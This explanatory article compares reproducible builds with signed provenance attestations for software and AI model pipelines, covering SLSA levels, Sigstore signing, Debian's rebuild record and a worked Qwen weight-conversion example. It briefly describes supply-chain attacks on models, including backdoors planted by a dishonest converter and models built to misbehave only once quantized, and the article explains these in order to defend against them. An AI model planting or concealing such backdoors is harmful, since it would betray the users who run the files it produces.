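# Build provenance attestations and reproducible builds for AI pipelines

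## What a build is and two ways to check one

Build provenance is a record of which system built a piece of software, from which inputs and with which settings. People who run software usually download a finished file instead of building it themselves, and assume that it came from the source code or data its publisher names. Users can check that assumption in two ways. One is to repeat the build and compare the results bit for bit, which works when the build is reproducible, meaning that the same inputs in the specified environment always give identical output. The other is to accept a signed record from the system that ran the build. Both methods began with ordinary programs but now also matter for AI systems, where the files include model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as well as code.

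### An AI pipeline as a chain of builds

*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) defines a build broadly as any transformation of inputs into outputs, including copying and packaging. The inputs are source code, dependencies (other people's code that the program needs), tools such as compilers, and configuration files. The process consists of the build scripts and the options used to run them. The environment consists of the operating system, its kernel and the file system. A build produces one or more artifacts, which are any files that a build step outputs, such as a binary or a container image (a program packaged with the libraries it needs). A change to the inputs, the process or the environment can change the output bytes, so the source code alone does not determine what the output should be.

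Model weights fit this definition. Google (2025) describes AI applications as the product of at least three stages: one team trains a large foundation model, another fine-tunes it for a particular task, and the result then goes into an application. Different teams or even different companies usually handle these stages, and they share models through hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle. One build turns source code and libraries into a container image with the serving code. Another turns base weights, a dataset and a training script into fine-tuned weights. Often a further build, weight conversion, changes trained weights to another file format or a lower numeric precision, without more training, so that they run on the available hardware. Each output becomes an input to a later step, so a tampered file early in the chain compromises everything after it.

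For the conversion step, Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, write the build as a function:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Here W is the original weights and Q is the converted file. The recipe θ fixes choices such as the precision of each part of the model. C is calibration data, which some conversions use to decide which weights to preserve most carefully, and M is everything in the file that is not weights, such as the tokenizer (the table that splits text into units the model can read). E is the environment, which includes the version of the conversion tool, the compiler that built it, and the processor type. The notation separates the file a developer usually signs, W, from the file many people run, Q.

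### Digests, signatures and the gap they leave

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the file's digest. Changing one bit of the file changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same digest, so a digest identifies exact bytes. Someone who downloads three gigabytes of weights from a mirror can compute the digest and compare it with the 64-character digest on the publisher's page.

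Only the holder of a secret key can use it to sign a digest, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The open-source project Sigstore offers a tool that signs models and checks their signatures. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows a user giving the tool a model, its signature and the expected signer's identity. The tool then checks that the signature matches the model and came from that signer.

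That protects the file in transit and in storage, but it doesn't show what went into the file. Suppose a developer signs its weights, and a volunteer converts them and signs the converted file. Both signatures are valid, but nothing connects them. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest converter could plant a backdoor in the converted file and still sign it validly. In the ecosystem they studied, the converter is usually a third party.

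Signing at the source does not remove the problem either. Google recommends that developers sign a model during training and that everyone downstream verify it before each use, but says the guarantee depends on trustworthy training infrastructure. An intruder on the training machine can alter the weights before anyone signs them. Signatures also convey little at present. When the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) launched its format for model signatures, it listed training data sources and the hardware used among the information still to be added. For fine-tuned models, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) finds no efficient mechanism in current practice for tying attestations about training data to the models derived from that data.

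Liu and Tsai conclude that binding Q to W requires someone to recompute Q from W and compare. That is right for a verifier who trusts no builder, but one who is willing to trust some builder or piece of hardware can check the binding another way. Most of the disagreement over the two methods is about how reasonable that trust is.

### Repeating the build

One file, a converted copy of the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, can illustrate both methods. The model's developer publishes the weights on Hugging Face. A third party converted them to GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, and published the result. D denotes the digest of the converted file.

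To check the build, a rebuilder (an independent party that repeats a build and publishes or compares the result) downloads the developer's weights at the same revision, installs the same version of the converter, runs it and computes the digest of the output. Liu and Tsai did this twice for the 16-bit version of the model, on a different machine from the publisher's, and both outputs matched the published file bit for bit. When they switched to a newer release of the converter, the weights were the same but the metadata differed, which is enough to change the digest. They tested only one repository, so their result shows that such a check can work but is little evidence of how often it would.

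A match is strong evidence that the published file has the bytes an honest conversion gives, regardless of who made it or what was running on their machine. A mismatch is harder to interpret, since either tampering or an unnoticed difference in the environment could have caused it. The standard definition therefore includes the environment. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the specified artifacts, and it makes the authors or distributors responsible for specifying which features of the environment count.

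The rebuilder has to trust only its own machine, the converter's code and the hash function. Most users will not take the trouble to rebuild and will rely on other people's rebuilds. Those users need at least one of the rebuilders whose agreement they require to be honest, and the rebuilders must actually be independent. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification that grades how far a user can trust a build's provenance, describes how this independence can fail. If every rebuilder runs the same pipeline software and a build request can trigger a flaw in it, one attacker can take over all of them.

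Users who rely on rebuilders also need to find the results in a place that nobody can secretly edit. A transparency log is a public append-only record whose operators cannot alter or remove entries without detection. It stores entries in a Merkle tree, where each digest covers the digests below it, so one short value at the top depends on every entry. *Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes the two proofs that such a log supplies. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, and a consistency proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. The guarantee depends on enough honest parties watching the log and comparing what they see. Sigstore's log, Rekor, already records signing events for models, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes, and anyone can check a model's signature against it. Liu and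 Tsai propose that rebuilders post signed reports of matches and mismatches to a log of this kind, which would prevent anyone from hiding a bad result.

Rebuilding requires access to the inputs. This is easy enough when the weights and converter are open. But a company that fine-tunes on private data cannot share that data with outsiders, so its customers cannot repeat the fine-tuning, even if it is deterministic.

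### Accepting a record of the build

In the second method, the builder (the system that runs the build step) produces a provenance attestation, which is a signed, machine-readable record of the artifact's digest, the builder's identity, the inputs and the parameters. An attested builder is one whose signed provenance a consumer accepts instead of repeating the build. SLSA distinguishes an attestation from a plain signature, which conveys a single bit about the file and requires the signer and verifier to agree beforehand on what that bit means. An attestation's content is explicit, and the signature only shows who made the statement.

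For the converted Qwen file, an attestation in SLSA's format would have D as its subject. It would identify the builder, list parameters such as the choice of 16-bit output, and list the dependencies, including the developer's weights and the converter's source code, each with a digest. The consumer checks, in order, that the signature belongs to a builder they already trust, that the digest of the file they have equals D, and that the recorded inputs and parameters match what they expected. They don't need a copy of the original weights to do this. SLSA treats the completeness of the dependency list as best effort, even at its highest current build level, so a consumer who cares which weights went in must check that the list includes them.

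Some AI software already ships with records of this kind. ONNX, a project for exchanging models between frameworks, includes attestations with its releases on the Python package index. According to ONNX, users can use them to confirm that the project's own automated build service built and published the file.

Relying on an attestation requires trusting the builder. In SLSA, the builder's identifier represents everything that must behave honestly for the record to be true, including hardware, software, staff and organisations. If an administrator of the build service lies, or an intruder gets the signing key, the consumer's check still passes. With reproducible builds, a second rebuilder can expose a false report from the first by running the same conversion, but a false attestation about a build that nobody can repeat may go undetected indefinitely.

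Hardware can narrow down whom the consumer has to trust. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area in which code runs protected from the machine's operator; an example is a virtual machine in a public cloud whose memory the cloud's own administrators cannot read. When it starts, the hardware computes a measurement, a digest of the software loaded into it. Arko and Asad give the rule by which the measurement grows as each component loads:

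new measurement = digest(old measurement ‖ digest of the component)

The bars mean the two values are joined end to end. Since nobody can run a hash function backwards, the final value depends on every component and the order of loading. Changing one kernel boot option changes the measurement.

A hardware attestation is a report that contains this measurement and some data supplied by the code inside, signed with a key that traces back to the hardware maker or the cloud provider. A user can, for example, send a random number to a program that claims to run in a TEE and ask for it back inside a signed report, which shows that the report is fresh. The same mechanism can vouch for a build. A hardware-attested builder runs inside a TEE and puts the digest of its provenance into the report's data field, so that the hardware's signature covers the provenance as well. (SLSA warns against mixing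 up the two uses of "attestation": a provenance attestation is a statement about an artifact, and a hardware attestation is a statement about a running machine. The builder just described produces both.)

With such a builder, the consumer no longer has to trust the people who run the build service. They still have to trust the maker of the hardware and its firmware, and they need to know which measurement an honest builder should have. Arko and Asad make the builder's own system image reproducible, so that anyone can rebuild it and obtain that measurement. The two methods can therefore be combined. Hugenroth and colleagues present their hardware-attested design as a complement to reproducible builds and describe ways to use both, so that a user need not depend on a single hardware vendor. SLSA also accepts a set of independent rebuilders as one way to meet its requirements for a builder.

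### Three separate questions

A user of an AI system may want to know whether the inputs to a build were benign, whether the output came from those inputs, and whether the system is now running that output. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three.

Neither method checks whether a build's inputs are harmful. If the source code contains a backdoor, a faithful build reproduces it and the provenance correctly records where it came from. As Arko and Asad write, "Attestation proves identity, not intent." In a subtler attack, someone prepares a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once its weights are quantized (stored at lower precision). Liu and Tsai say their check cannot catch such attacks, because the conversion is faithful and a rebuilder would get exactly the same harmful file. Finding the problem requires inspecting and testing the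 model, though a provenance record identifies which weights to test.

A rebuild or a provenance attestation can establish whether the output came from the stated inputs, though each does so under different trust assumptions.

The last question is whether the operator is running the file that was built. An operator may have a converted file with digest D and flawless provenance and still load a different file, by mistake or on purpose. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can check by computing the digest when the file loads, which is in effect what Google advises when it says to verify before every use. A customer who uses the model over a network can't do this, but if the serving machine runs in a TEE, they can request a hardware attestation and read the measurement of the software running there, and of the weights if the system is set up to include them. The measurement is only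 a digest, so the customer needs a rebuild or a provenance attestation to connect it to known source code and weights. Without that connection, the customer can use it to confirm that the same thing is running today as yesterday, but not to identify what is running.

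## The case for reproducing the build

Rebuilding connects a digest to source code without requiring anyone to trust the builder. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) makes the case for ordinary software. Its typical vendor is a Linux distribution, an operating system made up of thousands of programs, or packages, which the vendor compiles before users download them. The paper assumes that users cannot fully trust the vendor's build machines or download servers. A user first decides which source code to trust, by auditing it or, more often, by trusting its developers. The user then runs the vendor's file only if its digest matches those from independent rebuilders, because an attacker on the vendor's machines cannot change the rebuilders' files.

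The protection grows quickly with the number of builders. Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of taking over any particular builder, and success against one does not help against the next. The chance of taking over the vendor and three rebuilders is then one in 10,000. If users insist that all four agree, a single honest rebuilder can expose the tampering. But a disagreement doesn't show which file is right, and a careless rebuilder can raise a false alarm. Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest that users might accept the digest that more than half of the builders report, in which case an attacker needs to control about half of them.

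Reproducible builds can also protect the developers themselves. Fourné, Wermke and colleagues interviewed 24 people from the Reproducible Builds community in 2022 for *It's like flossing your teeth*, and 14 of them described the method as a defence against coercion. One imagined a kidnapper who takes a developer's children and demands malware in a release. If other people routinely rebuild the release, the developer can truthfully say that those people would notice the malware, so the kidnapper has nothing to gain.

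The evidence that rebuilding catches attackers is much weaker than the argument for it. Of the 24 interviewees, who are among the people most likely to know of a security incident that reproducible builds had stopped or caused, 23 could not name one. In the one case named, a rebuild differed from the published package because the publisher's build had accidentally recorded the passphrase of a signing key and included it in the package. Lamb and Zacchiroli report a similar find in GBrowse, a program for viewing genomes. Its build generated a secret value, so everyone who installed the package got the same secret. Comparing two builds exposed the flaw because each contained a different secret.

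### Making a build deterministic

Lamb and Zacchiroli divide the causes of mismatches between builds into two classes. In the first, a detail of the build environment that should not matter, such as the time or a folder name, gets into the output. In the second, the build itself behaves randomly, and this affects the output.

Timestamps are by far the most common reason that two builds of the same source differ. In C, the compiler replaces `__DATE__` with the current date, so a program built on Monday differs from the same program built on Tuesday. The best fix is to leave the date out, since it does not identify the version of the source. Some file formats require a date. For these, the Reproducible Builds project introduced SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a setting that gives every build tool the same fixed time, usually that of the last change to the source. Folder names can also make builds differ.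 A program compiled in /home/lamby/tmp may contain that path, perhaps in an error message, and then will not match one compiled in /home/zack/tmp. The project worked with the developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, to add options that record relative paths instead.

Differences in file order are harder to spot. The Unix standard does not specify the order in which a system lists a folder's contents. The build of PikePDF, a Python library, joined its source files in whatever order the system listed them, so the output could vary between machines. Some file systems return one order far more often than others, so a developer may rebuild many times before seeing a difference. Sorting the list fixes this. Archives such as .zip and .tar files also store a time and owner for each file, which the packager has to set to fixed values.

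Parallel tasks can finish in any order, so a build that writes results as they arrive can produce different output on each run. The remedy is again to sort the results before writing them. Parallel arithmetic on model weights is harder to make reproducible, because the order of floating-point additions can change the sum. Unused gaps in a file format can also differ between runs, because they can contain whatever was in memory unless the program fills them with zeros.

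Early projects such as Bitcoin and Tor ran their builds inside a sealed environment that looked the same every time. The environment hides the clock and folder names from the build, but it slows the build down and usually can't remove randomness within the build. Lamb and Zacchiroli prefer to fix the build tools instead.

The rebuilder also needs the original version of every tool, as Liu and Tsai's experience with the newer converter showed. Debian, a large Linux distribution, provides a .buildinfo file that lists the exact source version, the version of every dependency and the digests of the output. A rebuilder uses this file to recreate the original environment. In Reproducible Builds' *Supporter spotlight* (2026), Jochen Sprickerhof, who works on Debian's rebuilding service, explains that Debian therefore has to keep every old version of its build tools. The archive's index once turned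 out to be incomplete, and reimporting the data took more than two months.

To find the remaining problems, Debian's testers build each package twice in environments made as different as possible. They vary more than 30 things, including the clock, which they set 18 months ahead for the second build, and the order of files, which they reverse. When the outputs differ, a tool named diffoscope unpacks both and shows where they differ. Passing such a test proves only that none of the tested variations affects the build, not that the build is deterministic. Some developers interviewed by Fourné and colleagues complained of "moving goalposts", because a project could lose its reproducible status when someone discovered a new source of variation.

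One nondeterministic dependency can make a whole program unreproducible. If a program includes a library's compiled code and that code changes with every build, the program's digest changes too, however careful its own developers are. Hugenroth and colleagues point out that this applies even to dependencies that arrive as source code, and that the developer must then either get the dependency fixed or maintain a private copy. Debian's rebuilders partly avoid this problem by installing the same compiled dependencies that the original build used. The program's digest then matches, but this verifies only the last build step, and someone still has to trust the unreproducible library.

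### Debian's record

The Reproducible Builds project began in 2014, aiming to make all of Debian reproducible. Hugenroth and colleagues cite the project's dashboard, where the share of unreproducible packages fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release. Those figures come from the stress test with two deliberately different environments. Since 2024 the project has also run reproduce.debian.net, which takes the files Debian distributes and tries to reproduce them in the environment Debian recorded. Results from the two tests are not comparable. Some Debian developers call the newer test easy, but in a follow-up to the release team's announcement of May 2026, Gevers (2026) replies that it checks what users care about, whether anyone can reproduce the binaries they run.

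The service reproduced only about 33% of packages when it started. By September 2026, according to Sprickerhof, it reproduced more than 98%, with over 650 packages still to fix. Most of the early failures came from the rebuilding infrastructure rather than from Debian's packages. People disagree about how hard the rest will be to fix. Lamb and Zacchiroli wrote in 2021, when about 5% remained, that those packages needed the same kinds of fixes as earlier ones. Hugenroth and colleagues infer from the slow decline in the number of unreproducible packages that those remaining are particularly difficult, and Sprickerhof expects some of them to need a lot of work.

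Some groups of packages also reproduce less reliably than the averages suggest. For ordinary PC processors, *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) reports that 97.2% of packages reproduce in Debian's next release and 95.6% in the current one, but only 82.7% in the current release's security updates. The last figure is based on a small number of packages, 15 of which failed, but security updates are the ones users install most hurriedly.

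Debian has had a policy since 2017 that packages should be reproducible, and in May 2026 the release team made this a requirement. Gevers (2026) wrote in *bits from the release team* that "Debian must ship reproducible packages." The software that admits packages to the next release now blocks new packages that can't be reproduced and existing ones that have stopped being reproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and Levsen says that the team does not yet remove packages that were already unreproducible. Still, a mismatch now has a consequence for the people who can fix it. Levsen argues that reaching 100% reproducibility is a political decision, not a technical one.

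Results elsewhere depend heavily on how people build their software. Reproducible Builds (2026), in its February report, quotes a reproducibility rate of over 90% for more than 80,000 packages in Nix, a packaging system designed around fixed inputs. It also describes Oreofe Solarin's study of 2,000 GitHub repositories with instructions for building a container image. Only 56% of the repositories produced an image, and 2.7% of those images were bit-for-bit reproducible without changes. Changing the configuration of the build infrastructure made another 18.6% reproducible, leaving 78.7% unreproducible. AI serving code often ships as a container image, so Solarin's figures are a better guide than Debian's to what a team new to reproducibility will find.

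### Who does the rebuilding

A reproducible package gives no protection by itself. If an attacker replaces the compiled file on the vendor's server, the file will no longer match its source, but nobody will know until someone rebuilds it. Hugenroth and colleagues say the method brings real security benefits only when independent parties keep checking the files that vendors distribute.

For Linux distributions, volunteers do most of this with a program called rebuilderd, which watches a distribution's official packages and tries to reproduce each one. Levsen counts about five installations for Arch Linux, five or six for Debian and one for Fedora. He appeals for more, asking his audience whether they really want to put all their trust in him. openSUSE has instead added verification to its own build service, as Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in April. That is convenient, but the argument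 for reproducing builds depends on independent checks, which a distribution can't provide by checking itself.

When a rebuild doesn't match, a developer normally examines the diffoscope output, finds a harmless cause such as a timestamp, and sends a fix to the program's authors. This routine is good for finding bugs, but when hundreds of harmless mismatches are unresolved, a malicious one could easily be mistaken for another bug. As more packages become reproducible, the remaining mismatches become more informative.

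Users need some way to act on the results. Debian users can install a small program that lists which of their packages nobody has reproduced. On the example system in Levsen's talk, it listed 60 of 2,268 packages. In June 2026, Reproducible Builds (2026) showed how to set up a Debian system that installs only reproduced packages. Methods for reaching agreement between rebuilders are less developed. In 2021, Lamb and Zacchiroli described finding a practical way to agree on the valid digest as a future challenge, and in 2026 Levsen's talk still listed comparing results through transparency logs as future work.

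Google rebuilds packages for other people on a larger scale. Its OSS Rebuild service, described in *Introducing OSS Rebuild* (Suozzo, 2025), covers packages from the main public collections for Python, JavaScript and Rust, and requires no work from their maintainers. The service infers a package's likely build process from its published information, repeats the build and compares the result with the published package. If they match, it issues signed provenance in SLSA's format. If the published package contains code that is missing from the public source repository, Google issues no attestation. Google aims for complete coverage but rebuilds only the most popular packages, according to its *OSS Rebuild* documentation.

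Someone who relies on this provenance without repeating the build is trusting Google, so for them OSS Rebuild is an attested builder. But Google also publishes the build instructions, so anyone who doubts the result can repeat the build.

OSS Rebuild also uses a looser standard of equality. Before comparing two packages, it normalises them, which means removing differences that Google considers harmless, such as the way an archive was compressed. With N for that clean-up step, A for the published package and B for the rebuilt one, the test is

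digest(N(A)) = digest(N(B))

instead of digest(A) = digest(B). Many more packages pass, but the user now has to trust N as well, because an attacker could hide a change in anything that N discards. Suozzo calls this a semantic comparison. The term can promise more than that: Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, define semantic reproducibility as identical behaviour even when the bytes differ. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, whereas anyone can compare two digests. Some uses also rule out the looser standard altogether, such as software inside a TEE, where one changed byte changes the measurement.

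### Cost, closed source and signatures

Making an existing project reproducible takes a lot of ongoing work. Thirteen of the interviewees in Fourné and colleagues' study gave reasons against it, including repetitive tasks, fading enthusiasm and a lack of support from their organisations. One said that patches usually got no response. Hugenroth and colleagues note that Debian took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image.

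Supporters reply that the work has other benefits. Eighteen interviewees named better software quality as their main motive. One worked at a company where undeclared dependencies kept breaking the build, each time leaving about 500 people unable to build anything for half a day. Deterministic builds also let a company store the result of a step and reuse it whenever the inputs are unchanged, the benefit that mattered most to businesses. The effort is also partly shared. Levsen counts 4,347 fixed bugs related to reproducibility, most of them in the original projects, where every later user benefits from the fix. This reply is persuasive for large organisations and widely used tools, but less so for a small team with one awkward program.

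Closed source is a more serious objection, and Lamb and Zacchiroli concede that the method applies only where the source is widely available. A company can still rebuild its own software on separate machines, which protects it against an intruder on one of them. Its customers, however, have to take its word for the result.

Signatures inside a build create a different problem. In an example from Hugenroth and colleagues, a phone firmware build produces a boot loader, signs it and packs it into a larger image, so the signature affects the digest of the whole image. Outside rebuilders should not have the secret key, and even with it they would get a different signature, because typical signature schemes use fresh randomness each time. Lamb and Zacchiroli propose keeping signatures in separate files, though they admit that distributors would have to change their systems extensively. A rebuilder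 could also treat the published signature as an input and copy it into the new image. If the rebuilt boot loader is identical, the copied signature is valid and the whole image can match. For phone apps, Lamb and Zacchiroli also complain that the major app stores do not show users the digests they would need, and Reproducible Builds (2025) reported in October that Google's Play Store had broken reproducible builds for the messaging app Signal.

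Users may eventually be able to verify a build that is too difficult to repeat. The project's February 2026 report describes work by Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus, who run a compiler inside a special virtual machine that outputs a cryptographic proof along with the program. The proof shows that the claimed compiler produced the program from the claimed source, and a user can check it without trusting the builder or repeating the build.

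### A compromised compiler

The most serious objection to reproducing the build comes from the computer scientist Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", which predates the method. Thompson described a compiler with a hidden modification. It adds a backdoor when it compiles the program that checks passwords, and it adds the modification again when it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker can then delete every trace of the modification from the source code, because the compiled compiler passes it on. Rebuilders who use this compiler will all get the same bad file, and their agreement will make it look trustworthy.

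David A. Wheeler proposed an answer in 2005, known as diverse double-compiling, which Fourné and colleagues summarise. It uses a second, unrelated compiler to test the suspect one. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code and T the second compiler, and write C(s) for the program that compiler C produces from s. In the simplest case A is supposed to reproduce itself, so that A(s) = A. The tester runs two steps:

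X = T(s)

Y = X(s)

Suppose A is a compiler binary, s is its source code, and T is a second compiler. Compiling s with T produces X, and compiling s with X produces Y. X and A will usually have different bytes because T and A generate machine code differently. But X and A should both carry out the instructions in s, so they should give identical output for identical input. Compiling s with A reproduces A, so Y should match A bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's modification and T does not, X and Y will both be clean, and Y will not match A. The test requires a deterministic compiler, since otherwise A and Y could differ by accident. T must also be free of the same modification, so testers gain confidence by repeating the test with compilers from unrelated sources.

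The Bootstrappable Builds project addresses the same problem by reducing the amount of compiled code that anyone has to trust at the start. Lamb and Zacchiroli report that a binary of about 6 KB was enough to start a chain that leads through TCC, a small C compiler, to GCC and then to almost all other build tools. They add that Thompson would probably still find 6 KB too much. More recently, Laurent Huberdeau wrote pnut, a compiler that can build itself and TCC from readable source files using any standard Unix command shell. Since several independent shells exist, a tester can run the first step in each and compare the results.

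Thompson's attack works just as well against a builder that signs provenance. A hosted service with a modified compiler could accurately record its inputs and sign the record, and still produce output that contains the backdoor. Ruling out the backdoor with Wheeler's test would first require a reproducible build of the compiler.

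## The case for trusting a hosted builder

Users will never rebuild most of the software they run, and usually nobody rebuilds it for them. Volunteers and Google rebuild some open-source software, but normally nobody rebuilds a company's private code or a model that a hobbyist converted. According to SLSA, a company that keeps its code private would have to run several independent rebuilders of its own, which would probably cost too much.

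A hosted builder is a service, such as GitHub Actions or Google Cloud Build, that runs builds on managed machines instead of a developer's own computer. It writes and signs provenance during the original build, so the build doesn't have to be deterministic and the inputs can stay private. Checking that provenance is also far quicker for the consumer than rebuilding.

The method also scales well. Examining a builder's security is slow and expensive, but once someone has done it, a program can check every file from that builder automatically. With provenance, people who install open-source packages need to trust only a few builders to connect each package to its public source code, rather than thousands of developers, any of whom could upload a malicious file or have their password stolen by someone who does.

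The company that runs the builder does most of the work. According to SLSA, its highest level will probably require significant changes to existing builders, but the operator makes those changes once for all its customers. A team whose builds already run on such a service may only have to turn on a feature or call a shared workflow, which is a file of build instructions that several projects use.

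### Build levels 0 to 3

Version 1.2 of SLSA grades builds from Level 0 to Level 3 and divides a builder into two parts. The build environment is the machine or container where the customer's build steps run. The control plane, which customers must not be able to control, starts each build and, from Level 2, writes the provenance.

Level 0 has no requirements. Level 1 requires provenance that identifies the output by its digest and describes the builder, the process and the main inputs. The provenance may be incomplete and unsigned, so anyone can forge it. It still helps catch mistakes, such as a release built from code that was never in the official repository.

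Level 2 addresses tampering after the build. The build must run on a hosted builder, and the control plane must generate and sign the provenance. Changing the file later makes its digest differ from the one in the provenance, and changing the provenance invalidates the signature. The builder must also have some control to prevent customers from falsifying the provenance, but SLSA sets no minimum strength for it, so a determined attacker may find it easy to get around. The level is meant to deter people who would risk their job or prosecution by trying. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, offers provenance at this level. According to SLSA, it works well against an impostor who publishes a package under a familiar name, because the impostor cannot produce provenance from the real project's repository.

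Level 3 addresses tampering during the build, whether by another customer of the builder, someone with stolen credentials or an insider on the project. The control plane must now generate or verify the provenance, with a few exceptions such as the output's digest. The builder must also isolate builds from each other, even within the same project.

SLSA's isolation rules say that a build must not be able to reach the builder's secrets, especially the key that signs provenance, because a build with that key could sign false provenance for itself. Builds running at the same time must not be able to influence each other, for example by changing each other's memory, and a build must not leave anything behind for a later one. Suppose an attacker's build replaces `make`, a common build tool, with a malicious version, and the next customer's build runs on the same machine. The second build's provenance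 would list only legitimate inputs, but its output would contain whatever the malicious tool added. A Level 3 builder therefore creates a fresh environment for every build.

Caches need a separate rule because builders deliberately keep them between builds to save time. In one of SLSA's examples, a cache stores compiled files under the digest of their source file alone. An attacker compiles the unmodified file `auth.cc` with an option that makes its access check always succeed. Later builds that look up the same source file then include the attacker's compiled version. Level 3 forbids this attack, called cache poisoning, by requiring the same output whether or not a build uses the cache. A builder can comply by storing each entry under a digest of everything that went into it, including the compiler and its options, and by letting only the control plane write entries. The rule also matters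 for AI pipelines, since a conversion service might cache gigabytes of base weights to avoid downloading them for each job.

The last rule concerns remote access. Some services let project owners log in to a running build to debug it, which could also let them alter the output. At Level 3, the builder must record any such interaction in the provenance, where a consumer can see it.

These rules make sure a well-intentioned build runs securely, but they don't stop a project from writing a careless build that downloads unverified files or sends part of the work to an outside machine. A level applies only to one build, not to its dependencies, so a converted model can reach Level 3 even if the original weights have no provenance. SLSA limits levels this way because, if a level depended on everything upstream, nobody could reach it until the people at the start of the chain had.

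### The old Level 4 and the Source track

The first draft of SLSA, version 0.1, had a single scale that went up to "SLSA 4". According to SLSA, the top level included four requirements that the current Build levels lack. Projects had to pin their dependencies, so that every build used exactly the same inputs. Builds had to be hermetic, which roughly means they ran without network access. The provenance had to list every dependency. Builds also had to be reproducible, so that other builders could corroborate the provenance.

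Version 1.0 removed this level and split the scale into tracks. SLSA's *Security levels* explains that tracks recognise progress in one area of security without requiring progress in another. The four requirements may return in a future Build Level 4. Hermetic builds in particular require substantial changes to the builder and to each build. Version 1.0 also dropped the fields in which a builder could declare a build reproducible or its list of inputs complete. Consumers now have to infer both from what they know about the builder. Level 3 provenance therefore does not guarantee that anyone else can repeat the build.

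Requirements for source code returned in version 1.2 as a separate Source track with four levels. Level 1 requires a version control system such as Git. Level 2 adds a permanent history and source provenance, which records who made each change, when, and which rules applied. At Level 3, the hosting system must continuously enforce the organisation's own rules, such as requiring tests to pass. At Level 4, two trusted people must review every change to protected branches.

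SLSA defines source as something that people wrote or reviewed directly. The Source track can therefore cover a conversion script but not trained weights, which are the output of an earlier build and enter the conversion as a dependency.

### Provenance for a weight conversion

Suppose the volunteer who converted Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to GGUF moves the job to a hosted builder. The provenance, in SLSA's format, might contain the following.

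| Field | What it records | Value for this job |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | The artifacts the provenance covers | The GGUF file's name and its digest D |
| `predicateType` | The kind of statement | SLSA build provenance, version 1 |
| `buildType` | The template for running the build and reading its parameters | A workflow run by the hosted service |
| `externalParameters` | Choices made by whoever requested the build | The workflow's repository and branch, the model and its revision, 16-bit output |
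| `internalParameters` | Values set by the builder | The type of machine |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Files the build fetched | Exact versions of the workflow and converter, and the digest of the original weights |
| `builder.id` | The builder the consumer has to trust | The hosted service in its Level 3 mode |
| `metadata` | Details of this run | Run number, start time and finish time |

Even at Level 3, the customer's build steps may supply the digest in `subject` without the control plane checking it. SLSA argues that this is harmless because a malicious build could always copy an honest file from its input to its output and truthfully claim to have produced it. The provenance would still name the malicious build's own repository, so a consumer who expects the official one would reject it.

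External parameters need the most attention because an attacker who can request a build can choose them. They must be complete at Level 3, and the consumer must check them. SLSA advises builders to keep them few and simple. If the volunteer passed a long list of conversion commands, every consumer would have to judge whether the list was safe. If the commands are in a file in the repository, consumers only need to check the repository and branch. Internal parameters need no check because the consumer already trusts the builder, but they may help someone who wants to repeat the conversion.

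The original weights are the most important input to a conversion, but the format classes them as a dependency. The builder doesn't have to list every dependency, so the record may omit them. To avoid this, the volunteer can make the weights' digest an external parameter and write the script to stop if the downloaded weights don't match it. Anyone who checks the parameters and trusts the script then knows which weights were used.

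A builder's identifier has to be specific enough to show how much protection the builder offers. GitHub Actions, for instance, can run jobs on GitHub's machines or on customer-supplied ones, and a consumer may trust only GitHub's. If a service has modes with different security, SLSA requires a different identifier for each.

### Signing without a permanent key

Traditionally, a publisher signs files with a key it keeps for years, and a thief who copies the key can sign malicious files until someone notices. Sigstore replaces this long-lived key with one that lasts for a single signing. The signer proves its identity through OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one online service confirm an identity to another.

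For the Qwen conversion, signing goes as follows:

1. The hosted service issues an identity token for the job, which names the repository, the workflow and the branch.
2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio.
3. Fulcio checks the token and returns a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow. It expires after a short time.
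4. The program signs the provenance with the private key, then discards the key.
5. It records the signature and certificate in Sigstore's transparency log and keeps a proof that the entry is there.

The volunteer publishes the provenance, signature, certificate and log proof alongside the model. Sigstore notes that users can verify such a signature even after the certificate has expired. The log entry is evidence that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

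The log can also expose misuse, because a rogue insider who signs in a company's name leaves a public entry, but someone has to look for it. The package page for *model-signing 1.1.1*, which signs models with Sigstore, advises signers to monitor the log for unexpected uses of their identity.

With no permanent key to steal, an attacker has to target the identity token. Anyone who obtains it while the job is running can get a certificate in the workflow's name, as attackers did in the TanStack compromise of May 2026. The Level 3 rule on secrets is therefore as important for short-lived identities as for permanent keys, and a builder must keep the signing identity out of reach of the build steps.

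### What the verifier checks

Before checking any files, the verifier lists the builders it trusts, the signing identity it expects for each one, and the highest SLSA level it accepts from each. GitHub's identity may sign for GitHub's builder, for example, but not for Google's. For each file, SLSA then recommends these checks:

1. Verify the signature on the provenance against the trusted identities.
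2. Check that the digest in `subject` matches the file.
3. Check that the statement is SLSA build provenance and not some other kind of attestation.
4. Look up the builder and signer in the list to find the level. An unknown pair gets Level 1 at most.
5. Compare the source repository, build type and external parameters with the expected values, and reject any parameter that is not recognised.
6. If the dependencies matter, check them and their own provenance as far as possible.

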